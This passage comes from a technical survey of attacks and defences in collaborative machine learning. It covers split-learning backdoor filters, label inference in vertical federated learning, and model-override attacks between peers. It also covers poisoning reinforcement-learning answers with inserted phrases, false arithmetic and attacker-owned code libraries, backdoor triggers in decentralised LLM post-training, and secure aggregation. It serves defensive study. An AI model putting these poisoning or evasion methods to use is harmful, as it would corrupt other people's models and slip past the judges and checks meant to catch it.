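The server accepts the newest version if it is among the $N/2+1$ lowest on both scores. Otherwise it returns to the most recent version that passes, and the next client starts from that version's first and last layers. The server doesn't ban anyone, so a wrongly rejected honest client can contribute again in the next round.

With ten clients, six versions of the model pass each of SafeSplit's two tests, so at least two pass both and the server always has one to return to. But four versions fail each test even if every client is honest, so the server can discard honest clients' training. With no attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 rounds was 66.6% with SafeSplit and 69.3% without it.

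In the main experiments, two of ten clients were malicious. The triggers were a coloured rectangle in the image or, in the first row, a striped background behind a car:

| Data | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, SafeSplit | Ordinary accuracy, no defence | Ordinary accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
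| MNIST | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| Traffic signs | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

SafeSplit kept backdoor success at 0% at every share of malicious clients tested, from 10% to 40%. Without a defense, the attack was weaker at the lower shares, so a lone attacker among ten would probably have a lower success rate than the table shows. Adapted versions of Krum, the FreqFed filter and added noise all failed to stop the backdoor. SafeSplit also stopped attackers who knew the rule and trained their updates to score well on both tests.

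SafeSplit's main gap is that the server checks only its own layers. It never sees the clients' layers, so it can't verify that a client hands over the ones it trained. Rieger and colleagues tried planting a backdoor only in the client's last layers, and this failed even without a defence. But in their standard network for CIFAR-10, those layers hold only 5,130 of the 11.2 million parameters, which leaves little room for a backdoor. The result may not carry over to another network they used, where the client's last layers have 4.2 million parameters. SafeSplit also assumes that at most $N/2 - 1$ clients are malicious, so it needs at least four clients to withstand one attacker.

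### Making each client check itself

Some of the same researchers later moved the check to the clients, partly because SafeSplit gives the server a lot of extra work. In *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), each client receives three earlier versions of the first and last layers, trains from the best one, and adds the result as a fourth. It then scores all four by the size of the low-frequency components in their updates, drops the worst, and recommends the one with the lowest score to the next client.

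A malicious client would skip this check, so it must also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify, without seeing the layers, that the client did the calculation correctly. A failed proof shows which client cheated. The scheme needs at least one clean model to start from, but not an honest majority. It reduced backdoor success to below 6% and added less than ten seconds of work for clients with a million parameters.

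The proof shows that the client ran the check, but not that it trained on honest data. The lowest score wins, and clients multiply the newest version's score by 0.7 to keep training moving. A poisoned version can therefore win if it is the newest, even when its original score is up to about 1.4 times that of its best rival.

The scheme may also make it easier for clients to spy on each other. A client receives the updates that produced the earlier versions, so it can see how individual clients changed the first and last layers. In federated averaging, it would see only the sum of their changes. Sheybani and colleagues acknowledge that passing on more versions increases the privacy risk.

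*Pigeon-SL* (2025) gives all clients a shared validation set to protect the model's performance from malicious participants. This avoids passing around old versions, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged could still go undetected.

### Inferring labels from the other half of the data

In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different attributes of the same people. For example, a car rental company knows which customers turned out to be risky, and a bank knows their finances. Each runs its own lower layers of the model on the attributes it holds. The rental company has the labels (whether each customer was risky) and usually also runs the server, whose upper layers combine the outputs of both sets of lower layers into a prediction. The bank receives gradients for its part of the model but is not supposed to learn the labels, which in a medical system might be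 diagnoses.

*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the bank can infer many of the labels. Joint training makes the bank's layers represent customers in a way that helps predict the label. After training, the bank adds its own output layers and trains them on a few people whose labels it knows. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy these labels from its own employees.

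In a test on CIFAR-10, two participants each held half of every picture. With 40 known labels, the attacker correctly inferred 80% of the 50,000 training labels. A network with the same design and the same 40 labels, but no joint training, got only 17% right, so most of the attacker's knowledge came from the collaboration. The attacker could also label examples outside the training data, though less accurately (63%).

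### Learning faster to gain influence

The attacker has followed the protocol so far, but it can do better by training its own layers faster, so that the joint model's predictions depend more on them. Suppose the prediction is $a + b$, the target is 1, and both numbers start at 0. The attacker controls $a$ and the honest participant controls $b$. Both receive the same error signal, so with equal learning rates each number ends at 0.5. If the attacker's learning rate is four times the honest participant's, $a$ reaches 0.8 and $b$ only 0.2, because the error disappears before $b$ has grown much.

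A learning rate that is simply too large would make training unstable, so the attacker adjusts the speed for each parameter. It keeps a running average $v$ of the gradient and computes

$$r = 1 + \gamma\, \frac{v_{\text{new}}}{v_{\text{last}}},$$

within fixed limits. It then uses $r\,v_{\text{last}}$ in place of the ordinary average for its next step. With $\gamma = 1$, the value in the experiments, a steady gradient gives $r = 2$ and doubles the step, while a reversal reduces $r$ below 1 and slows the parameter down.

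| Data | Known labels | Passive attack | Active attack | Joint model, normal | Joint model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2% | 84.8% | 82.8% | 81.4% |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 40 | 72.1% | 78.2% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| Clicks on advertisements | 100 | 68.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Breast tissue images (F1 score, where 1 is perfect) | 70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Across six datasets, the manipulation added between 0.5 and 6 percentage points, so most of the leak occurs without it. Manipulation matters more when the attacker holds few of the attributes. When the attacker held an eighth of the attributes in the advertising data, the passive attack hardly worked, while the active one was right about 60% of the time. The joint model's accuracy barely changed, so the label holder would not notice the attack from its test results.

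The attack gets weaker as more participants join. On the breast tissue images, the active attacker's score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants and fell to 0.64 with ten. But when the attacker secretly added two attributes that other participants also held, the score with ten participants rose to 0.76.

Some systems have no upper layers, and the server just adds up the participants' outputs. The gradient that each participant receives for a class is then $p - 1$ if the class is correct and $p$ if it isn't, where $p$ is the predicted probability. Only the correct class has a negative gradient, so the attacker can determine every training label with certainty.

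### Defending the labels

Fu and colleagues tested four defences that alter the gradients before the server sends them out. Shokri and Shmatikov's 2015 method, which adds noise to the gradients and shares only some of them, worked well for systems without upper layers. With this defence, the attacker could read off 39% of the labels instead of 100%, and the joint model's accuracy was about 82%.

None of the four defenses worked well against the active attack on systems with upper layers. Lowering the attacker's accuracy to about 25% on CIFAR-10 with Shokri and Shmatikov's method also lowered the joint model's accuracy from 81% to about 40%. Rounding the gradients to a few fixed values did better but still lowered the joint model's accuracy to about 60%. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the label holder wants the other participant's layers to predict the label well, and the attack exploits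 that ability.

In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the lower layers mostly learn to group similar inputs, and that the attacks succeed only where those groups happen to match the labels, so their success is largely an illusion. When they tested this by giving the models new tasks, such as deciding whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, the reported accuracy of Fu and colleagues' passive attack fell from 93.9% to 18.7%.

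But most of this drop comes from how they measure accuracy. Guessing is right 50% of the time on odd and even but 10% of the time on ten digits, so they divide the new accuracy by five to make the two comparable. On this scale, even a perfect attack would score 20%. The reported 18.7% therefore means that the attacker got about 93% of the labels right, almost the same as before. When they merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, the same conversion implies that the attacker got 47% right, compared with 20% for guessing. The match between inputs and labels probably matters, but these results don't show that the leak disappears without it.

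Their proposed defence is more convincing. If the server takes over some of the participants' layers, the layers left with the participants learn less about the labels. Moving the cut by three layers reduced the passive attack's accuracy on CINIC-10 from 53% to 26% without making the joint model worse, but on MNIST accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. Liu and colleagues point out that moving the cut too far would expose the participants' attributes to the label holder, because values that have passed through fewer layers keep more of the raw data. They tested only honest-but-curious attackers, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against an attacker that speeds up its learning.

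Yan, Yao and colleagues (2025) address that attacker in *LADSG*. The server trains on softened labels, sends out substitute gradients that resemble the real ones, and watches for unusual gradient sizes that might indicate a manipulated learning rate. They report that these defenses reduce the success of all three of Fu and colleagues' attacks by 30% to 60%. *VMask* (2025) instead masks layers of the model and lets users choose how much protection they want.

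According to *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), a participant without labels can also corrupt the predictions by tampering with the intermediate values it sends, which plants a backdoor without changing any labels. *SecureSplit* (2026) tested several such attacks, one of which succeeded 72% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94% on MNIST. Noise added for differential privacy reduced this to 48% on CIFAR-10 but only to 92% on MNIST, so a label holder could not rely on noise alone to stop the attack.

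## Training among peers with no trusted server

Peer-to-peer training removes the server that federated and split learning rely on. Advocates argue that this improves privacy because no central party collects everyone's updates. But the server in federated averaging also hides clients' updates from each other, and removing it removes that protection.

### Averaging with neighbours

In each round of the standard algorithm, a peer $v$ takes a training step on its own copy of the model, sends the result $w'_v$ to a few neighbours, receives theirs, and computes

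$$w_v = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} w'_u ,$$

where $N(v)$ is the set containing the peer and its neighbours. What one peer learns spreads to the rest over many rounds, and the copies eventually agree.

Until then, each copy mostly reflects the data of its owner and nearby peers. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of peers connected in a chain. By the time the fifth peer's update reaches the first, averaging has reduced its weight to 1/54. A server averaging five clients would give it a weight of 1/5.

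A neighbour receives a model that contains a lot of information about one person's data. In federated averaging, only the server sees anything this specific. Connecting each peer to more neighbours mixes the models faster and reduces this leak, but it also lets an attacker see more individual models.

### What a curious neighbour learns

Pasquini and colleagues compared an honest-but-curious peer with an honest-but-curious client in federated learning. They trained image classifiers in networks of about 36 peers and used a simple membership test to identify other participants' training images. The peer identified its neighbours' images more accurately than the federated client identified other clients' images. This advantage disappeared only once all the copies of the model matched.

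An attacker can also recover a neighbour's individual gradient if it is connected to all of that neighbour's neighbours. Suppose the model has one parameter and the victim has two neighbours, the attacker and Bob, who are also connected to each other. In the last round, the attacker sent 1, Bob sent 2 and the victim sent 3. The attacker has seen all three numbers, so it knows that the victim's new starting point is their average, 2. If the victim next sends 2.3, the attacker can tell that the victim's own data moved the parameter by 0.3.

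Once the attacker has isolated the gradient, it can run gradient inversion as a server would. Pasquini and colleagues reconstructed images from a batch of 16 this way. The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim's neighbours are, because it can average different combinations of the models it received and see which result is closest to the victim's next model.

### Taking over a neighbour's model

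A malicious peer can do more because it can send a different model to each neighbour. In the "echo attack", it sends a victim's own contribution back to the victim, which averages it into its model. The victim's model then fits the victim's data too closely and reveals more about that data. In the tests, the attack increased this overfitting about fourfold.

The "state-override attack" gives the attacker full control of the victim's model. It uses the same arithmetic as Blanchard's proof that one client can choose an average, but here the attacker can actually see the other contributions. If Bob now sends 2.1 and the victim's own model is at 2.3, an attacker who wants to move the victim to 10 sends 3 × 10 − 2.1 − 2.3 = 25.6. The victim averages the three numbers and gets 10.

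The attacker can use this to give the victim a model designed to make the next gradient reveal as much as possible about the victim's data. Pasquini and colleagues used this method to reconstruct images from a batch of 64. The attacker could also install a backdoor. The attack works best if the attacker sends its model last, but using the previous round's models gave comparable results.

Limiting how much each neighbour can change a peer's model makes the override harder. But the peer then relies more on its own data, so the models it sends out reveal more about that data. In the tests, a robust rule of this kind tended to strengthen the echo attack.

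Pasquini and colleagues conclude that peer-to-peer training never protects users better than federated learning does. This is convincing for attacks by other participants but less so as an overall comparison, because a federated client must also trust a server that sees everyone's updates, whereas a peer with four neighbours exposes its model to only those four. They answer that in most such systems an attacker can connect to whomever it likes. They accept that peers can be safe if they connect only to people they trust, and a few hospitals that know each other might be able to set up such a network.

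### Replacing the server with a committee

Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, keep the server's averaging step but divide the server's job among randomly chosen peers, so that no single peer sees another's update or controls the result. Each round runs as follows:

1. All peers contribute random bits, which together select a committee.
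2. Each peer trains on its own data, splits its update into pieces called shares, and sends one share to each committee member.
3. The committee checks that every update has a valid form, without seeing the updates.
4. The members combine their shares to compute the new global model and send it to everyone. Each peer accepts the version that most members sent.

The scheme requires the committee to add numbers that none of its members knows. Suppose one peer wants to share the number 3 among three members. It picks a random slope, say 2, and draws the line $3 + 2x$. Each member gets one of the line's heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 5, 7 and 9. Any two members could work out the line and find the 3, but one member alone could not. A second peer shares the number 1 with the line $1 + 5x$, giving 6, 11 and 16. Each member adds its two shares, and the results, 11, 18 and 25, lie on the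 line $4 + 7x$. The members can now reveal the sum, 4, without revealing the 3 or the 1. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share gives no information about the number.

The committee can also apply a robust rule. In the version with the least overhead, each peer sends one bit per parameter showing whether its local value is above or below the global one. The committee only has to check that each submitted value is a 0 or a 1, because any list of bits could have come from some local model, and the rule is designed to tolerate bad local models. A malicious peer can still vote the wrong way on every parameter, but it gains no extra influence from an extreme local value.

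With 1,000 peers and a model of 100,000 parameters, this version took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. Training typically needs at least 1,000 rounds, or about 13 hours. These times cover one committee member's aggregation work but not the time needed to send data. Centred clipping gave more accurate models in fewer rounds, but each round took about 30 times as long.

In the tests, the running time grew in proportion to the number of parameters. If that trend continued, a 17-million-parameter adapter, like the one for Llama described earlier, would take more than two hours per round even in the fastest version of the protocol. The protocol is practical for small models, such as the fraud detector for a group of banks that Franzese and colleagues have in mind, but not yet for language models.

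The security proof requires more than half of the committee to be honest. Franzese and colleagues use a committee of 46, which keeps the chance of a dishonest majority below one in a trillion if about 10% of all peers are malicious. If 20% were malicious, the committee would need more than 100 members. A more complex robust rule needs two-thirds of the committee to be honest, which raises the size to 121. These figures hold only if nobody can register many fake peers. A consortium of five could put everyone on the committee and would be safe against one or two malicious members.

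The protocol hides individual updates, but every peer still receives the global model. As in federated averaging, a malicious peer can subtract its own update from the change in the model. It can also query the finished model for memorised text. Franzese and colleagues note that limiting what the trained model reveals would require differential privacy.

### Sharing answers instead of parameters

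Language models are too large for peers to exchange parameters often over ordinary internet connections. With reinforcement learning, peers can exchange short texts instead. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation, but many computers can do it separately, and sharing the answers takes little bandwidth. Each peer scores the answers it receives and trains its own model on them.

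When peers train by sharing answers rather than model updates, a malicious peer can't send a crafted update. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that a malicious peer can still corrupt the other peers' models by sending correct answers that contain harmful content.

The attack exploits the way a popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), assigns credit. For each question, GRPO collects a group of answers and gives each a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if the final answer is right and the format is correct, and 0 otherwise. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

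$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If 3 of 12 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive scores and lowers that of the others.

Every word in an answer gets the same score. If an attacker writes "All hail to the thief" at the start of a correct solution to a maths problem, those words get the same 1.73 as the calculation that earned the reward, so the model learns to write both. A separate reward for each word would solve the problem, but it would require a system already good enough at the task to judge every word.

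### Four kinds of poisoned answer

In the main experiments, four peers trained together, each with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and one peer was malicious. Each iteration used 32 questions with 12 answers per question, and the researchers ran every experiment five times. The attacker had the correct answers and worked solutions, which public training datasets often include. The attacks still worked in tests where the attacker had no answers and instead generated several solutions and assumed that the most common result was right.

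The researchers tried four kinds of poison:

- **An inserted phrase.** The attacker added the "thief" line to correct solutions.
- **False arithmetic.** The attacker's solutions stated that 2 and 2 make 5. In one example, the cost of two $2 cartons of milk becomes $5, but the next line carries on with the correct $4, so the final answer is right and earns the full reward.
- **A code library.** The attacker's programs imported a library of basic arithmetic functions that the attacker could own. It could make the library harmful later, once people were using the model.
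- **Needless length.** The attacker asked the model each question 80 times and submitted the longest of the answers with the highest reward. A model that learns to write at such length costs more to run.

| Poison | Effect on the honest peers' models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | In nearly 100% of answers within about 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
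| False arithmetic | About 90% success | Missed it | Stopped it only after about 50 iterations |
| Code library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needless length | Answers more than twice as long | Missed it | Missed it |

The honest models applied the false arithmetic to new problems and got them wrong. One model calculated that two people had taken 2 + 2 = 5 rides, then used five rides to work out the cost. The code attack succeeded less often, partly because many programs did not need any of the library's functions.

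A model with 3 billion parameters was also vulnerable, although most of the attacks took longer to work. Blagoev and colleagues attribute the delay to better answers from the honest peers. If the attacker's 3 answers are the only right ones in a group of 12, each scores 1.73. If 6 of the 9 honest answers are also right, the attacker's score falls to 0.58. If every answer is right, all the scores are zero and the models learn nothing from the group, including the poisoned answers. When all peers answer the same questions, the attack therefore works best on tasks that the honest models still often get wrong.

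An attacker has more power if each peer chooses its own questions and supplies all the answers to them. It can then mix poisoned answers with deliberate nonsense, which makes the poisoned ones look good by comparison. If a share $f$ of the group is poisoned and only those answers earn a reward, their combined push is proportional to

$$f \times \hat{A} = \sqrt{f(1-f)} ,$$

which is largest when half the answers are poisoned.

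The two arrangements also differ in how well they protect a large group from a single attacker. When all peers answered the same questions, the attack that inserted a phrase failed once the attacker's share of the answers was very low. But the attack that used false arithmetic remained almost as effective at lower shares when peers chose their own questions. The attacker supplied a quarter of all answers in the main experiments, so the results apply most directly to small groups.

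### Checking the tokens and judging the answers

Robust averaging rules don't help here because there are no updates to compare. Rejecting answers with unusual rewards would also be a mistake because a model just starting to learn a task needs its few lucky correct answers. A penalty for moving far from the original model gave minimal protection and slowed honest learning.

Blagoev and colleagues' first defence checks whether the shared model could have written an answer. All peers in this test have the same model and choose each token from its 50 most likely options. A peer runs each answer it receives through its own copy and rejects the answer if any token is outside the top 50. This check takes little compute, and it stopped the inserted phrase and the code library. It missed the false arithmetic, probably because a "5" after "2 + 2 =" is unlikely but still among the top 50. It also missed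 the long answers, because they came from the model. The check doesn't work if peers train different models.

A stricter version would have every peer publish the random seed it used to generate its answers, so that others could reproduce them exactly. In principle this would stop all four attacks, but Blagoev and colleagues did not test it. The method requires different computers to produce bit-for-bit identical results.

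The second defence uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters to criticise each answer and decide whether to accept it. Rejected answers get zero reward. In a separate test, this judge accepted 3.75% of answers with the inserted phrase and 1.54% of those with false arithmetic, but only 74.75% of good honest solutions. If a quarter of the submissions were malicious answers with the inserted phrase, about 1.6% of the accepted ones would still contain it. Rejecting about a quarter of good honest solutions could also slow the peers' learning or teach them to write in whatever style the judge accepts.

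Without the written criticism, the judge accepted 95% of honest solutions but also 86% of those with the inserted phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of honest solutions and did slightly better on arithmetic, but it let through 37% of the inserted phrases, perhaps because its evaluation focused on the maths. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a 14-billion-parameter judge is sufficient, but these results show that the right choice depends on the attack.

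Blagoev and Ersoy work at Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised training systems, so they know the setting well but also have an interest in showing that it can be made safe. In their abstract, they credit the defences with preventing everything except the long answers. This overstates the result, because the token check missed the false arithmetic and the judge took about 50 iterations to suppress it. A length limit would cap the long answers but could also cut off honest solutions to hard problems. The attackers in these tests did not try to evade the defences, and Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might add text to an answer to make the judge accept it.

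### How open training runs check strangers

Several projects have trained language models with help from strangers. The data are public, so a malicious participant has nothing private to steal from the others, but it could still corrupt the model.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which volunteers' computers generated answers for the reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion parameters. Trusted validators checked the answers, and only trusted computers trained the model on them, so the project reintroduced a central party for the most sensitive steps.

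The main check uses a compact fingerprint of the values inside the model as it processes an answer. A validator runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced this method and reports that it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm.

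The fingerprint proves only that the right model processed the text. Someone could write an answer with a model that needs less compute, run it through the correct one, and submit a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checks whether the tokens have the probabilities expected from the correct model. It also checks for answers that stop early, assigns questions so that volunteers can't pick easy ones, and requires reported rewards to fall within a set range. If an answer file fails a check, its sender is penalized and removed from the run.

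These checks mainly target people who want credit without doing the work, and none of them examines what an answer means. Assigning the questions would hinder the false-arithmetic attack, which needs problems where 2 and 2 occur. But a short inserted phrase might barely change the token statistics of an answer thousands of words long. A volunteer could also generate many genuine answers and submit only those with a trait they want the model to learn, as in the attack with long answers. That attack would be harder here because INTELLECT-2 reduces the reward for missing a target length. An answer 2,000 tokens too long loses 0.6 points, while a correct solution earns 1. But volunteers report the rewards themselves, and a range check alone would not catch someone who gave full marks to a wrong answer.

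Other projects let strangers send updates. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with anyone who wanted to join and paid them in cryptocurrency. Their system, Gauntlet, has a validator that tests a sample of the updates in each round. For an update $\Delta$, it computes

$$\text{score} = L(w) - L(w - \beta\Delta),$$

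the amount by which a small step along the update reduces the model's loss $L$ on ordinary text. The validator also assigns each participant its own portion of the data and checks whether the update helps more on that portion than on other text. A participant who copies somebody else's update fails this test. Only the participants with the best records contribute to the model, and the system scales their updates so that none can dominate by size.

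In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet in training a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each round. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. The project therefore produced a usable model with open participation, but this is little evidence of how it would have withstood a determined attacker.

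Like an accuracy test, the score would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. An attacker could train honestly on its assigned data, add backdoor examples, and still rank among the top participants. With about 17 updates per round, the attacker would supply roughly 6% of each change to the model and could do so round after round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the scoring could miss malicious behaviour.

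Gauntlet would also be a poor choice for private data. Participants upload their updates to online storage where all the others can read them individually, much as neighbours can in peer-to-peer averaging. This doesn't matter for public web text, but it would allow the attacks that Pasquini and colleagues describe if the data were hospital records.

Participants in *Covenant-72B* each needed at least eight high-end Nvidia B200 chips, because everyone trained the whole model. Splitting the layers among participants would let people with less hardware join, but would also create another opening for attackers. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) by Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, an attacker who controlled only one part of a language model planted a trigger word that reduced the share of safe responses from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further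 safety training. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes checking the intermediate values and gradients that participants pass to each other. This method detected nearly all malicious participants when they were a small share of the total, but an attacker who keeps those values close to normal may be harder to find.

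## Secure aggregation when clients may send false inputs

In the open training runs just described, a validator can test each update because anyone can read it. Clients with private data need to hide their updates, since a server that sees individual updates can run the strongest versions of the privacy attacks. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard protocol, which hides a malicious client's update just as effectively as an honest client's.

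### Masks that cancel in the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number $R$, as hours do on a clock. Take $R = 100$ and the three clients with updates of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose clients 1 and 2 share the mask 40, clients 1 and 3 share 75, and clients 2 and 3 share 10:

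| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +40, +75 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | −40, +10 | 72 |
| 3 | 3 | −75, −10 | 18 |

The messages add up to 106, which wraps around to 6, the correct sum. A single message reveals nothing about the client's update, because a message of 16 could come from any update from 0 to 99.

A real update may have millions of entries and needs a mask of the same length. To avoid sending such long masks, each pair of clients uses a standard key-agreement method to derive a short secret seed, which both clients expand into the same mask with a pseudorandom generator.

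### When a client drops out

Phones often lose their connection. If client 3 disappears before sending its message, the server has 16 + 72 = 88 instead of 3. The extra 85 comes from the masks that client 3 shared with the other two. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into shares at the start and gives one to each of the others. Any $t$ clients can then help the server rebuild a missing client's key and remove its masks.

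This repair can expose a client's update. If client 3 was only slow, its message of 18 may arrive after the server has learned its masks. The server can then add 85, get 103, and recover the update, 3. A malicious server could cause this on purpose by falsely reporting that client 3 had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore give each client $u$ a second mask that it shares with nobody, generated from its own seed $b_u$. The client sends

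$$y_u = x_u + \text{PRG}(b_u) + \sum_{v>u} \text{PRG}(s_{u,v}) - \sum_{v<u} \text{PRG}(s_{v,u}) \pmod R,$$

where $x_u$ is its update, $s_{u,v}$ is the seed it shares with client $v$, and PRG is the pseudorandom generator. Clients hold shares of $b_u$ as well. The server may ask for shares of a client's key if that client dropped out, or of its seed $b_u$ if it did not, and honest clients never hand over both. To stop a malicious server from giving different clients different lists of who dropped out, the clients also sign the list and check each other's signatures.

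With 500 clients and updates of 100,000 entries, each client needed less than a second of computing time. The server needed 2 seconds when nobody dropped out. When 10% of clients did, it needed 62 seconds because it had to recreate the masks that each missing client shared with each remaining one. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as the main obstacle to using the protocol with large groups.

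### What the security proof covers

Bonawitz and colleagues prove that if the server is honest, no group of clients, even malicious ones, learns anything about the others' updates from the protocol's messages. They also prove that a malicious server working with $n_C$ of the $n$ clients learns no more than a sum over at least $t - n_C$ honest clients, provided that $2t > n + n_C$. With ten clients and $t = 7$, for example, a server helped by three of them can learn only a sum over at least four honest clients. This guarantee against a malicious server also requires a trustworthy register of the clients' keys, since the server could otherwise invent all of a victim's supposed partners.

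In the protocol, only the server receives the sum. The proof about clients does not cover the next step, in which every client receives the new global model and can subtract its own update from the change in the model.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes the aim as hiding everything except what the sum itself reveals. That exception matters in a small group. If client 3 in the example drops out and client 2 tells the server its update, the server can subtract that update from the sum to find client 1's, even though every mask worked as designed.

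The proof also does not establish that the updates are sensible. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a malicious client can send values outside the agreed range, or double its real values, which would be harder to notice. It can also send faulty shares or messages to make the round fail.

### Why the server cannot inspect the update

In the model-replacement example, nine clients return parameters near 0.50 and the attacker submits 4.50, for a total of 9.00. Ten honest clients who each submitted 0.90 would produce the same total, so a server that sees only the sum cannot tell the two cases apart. It also cannot use the median, the trimmed mean or Krum, which all need the individual values. The server can still test the resulting model, but a well-made backdoor would pass the test. If someone discovered the backdoor later, the server would have no record of who had sent it.

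One defense is for each client to supply a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update obeys a rule. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this in 2017 but estimated that a single such proof would require more resources than the whole protocol. Later systems made these proofs much more efficient.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds a size limit to secure aggregation. Each client first sends a commitment to every parameter in its update. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it.

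A simple version raises a public number $g$ to the power of the secret. With $g = 5$ and arithmetic that wraps around at 23, the secret 3 becomes $5^3 = 125$, which leaves a remainder of 10. With very large numbers, nobody can work backwards from the result to a random secret. But if the secret can take only a few values, anyone can try them all: $5^1$ gives 5, $5^2$ gives 2, and $5^3$ gives 10. RoFL prevents this by including a random number $r$:

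$$c = g^{w} h^{r},$$

where $w$ is the parameter's value and $h$ is a second public number. Multiplying the clients' commitments adds up their exponents. The server learns the total of the random numbers through secure aggregation, removes it, and is left with $g$ raised to the sum of the updates. The possible sums are few enough for the server to find the right one by searching.

The client then proves either that every parameter lies within a set range or that the update's overall length is below a limit. Wrap-around can make the measured length too small. For example, if numbers wrapped around at 100, a parameter of 10 would have a square of 0 and add nothing to the length. A client that proves the length must therefore also prove that each parameter is small enough to avoid this.

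RoFL hides individual updates even from a malicious server colluding with a limited share of the clients, but its checks protect the model only if the server follows the protocol. If a client's proof fails, the server flags the client and discards its update. If even one client tampers with its masks so that they do not cancel, the server detects this but has to abandon the round and try again with other clients.

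Lycklama and colleagues measured the time per round with 48 clients:

| Task | Parameters | Secure aggregation only | With a limit on length | With a limit on each parameter, random checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 s | 131 s | 20 s |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 62,000 | 2 s | 280 s | 38 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 273,000 | 21 s | 2,250 s (estimate) | 131 s |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 s | 5,623 s (estimate) | 1,114 s |

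The method in the last column is much faster because the server checks only a random selection of parameters, which it chooses after the clients have committed to their values. If at least 0.5% of the parameters break the limit, a check of about 3,700 randomly chosen parameters will miss the violation less than once in 100 million times. A client that breaks the limit in only a few parameters would probably escape detection. Lycklama and colleagues think a successful attack of this kind would have to be extremely sophisticated.

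Random checks do not reduce the amount of data a client sends. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a client sent 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection. At the same size per parameter, a client would send about 3.3 gigabytes every round for an adapter with 17 million parameters.

### Clients that check each other

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider range of rules. The server can choose any test made up of additions and multiplications on one client's update, such as a limit on its length or a comparison with a public reference. Krum and the median do not qualify because they compare different clients' updates.

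Each client splits its update into shares for the other clients, as in the committee scheme of Franzese and colleagues, and adds shares of a proof. The proof encodes the inputs of every multiplication in two polynomials, $f$ and $g$, and the results in a third, $h$. If the client calculated correctly, $h$ equals $f \cdot g$ everywhere. A false $h$ can match the product at only a few points, so the other clients use their shares to test the equation at one random point.

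Some of these checkers may send false shares. The correct shares of a secret all fall on one curve, so the server can find the curve that fits most of the shares it receives and ignore the rest. For instance, if the shares should fall on a straight line and the server receives 5, 7, 9, 20 and 13, it can tell that the 20 is false.

This works if the number of malicious clients is below $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$, so a group needs at least seven members to withstand one malicious client. As with RoFL, even a malicious server cannot read individual updates, but the server must enforce the rule honestly. If it excludes a client whose update was valid, that client can prove this from public records, and the honest clients stop the round.

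When a client cheats, the server removes its update and continues the round with the others. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues stress this because if a system could only detect a bad update and abort, one client could block training indefinitely by sending a bad update every round.

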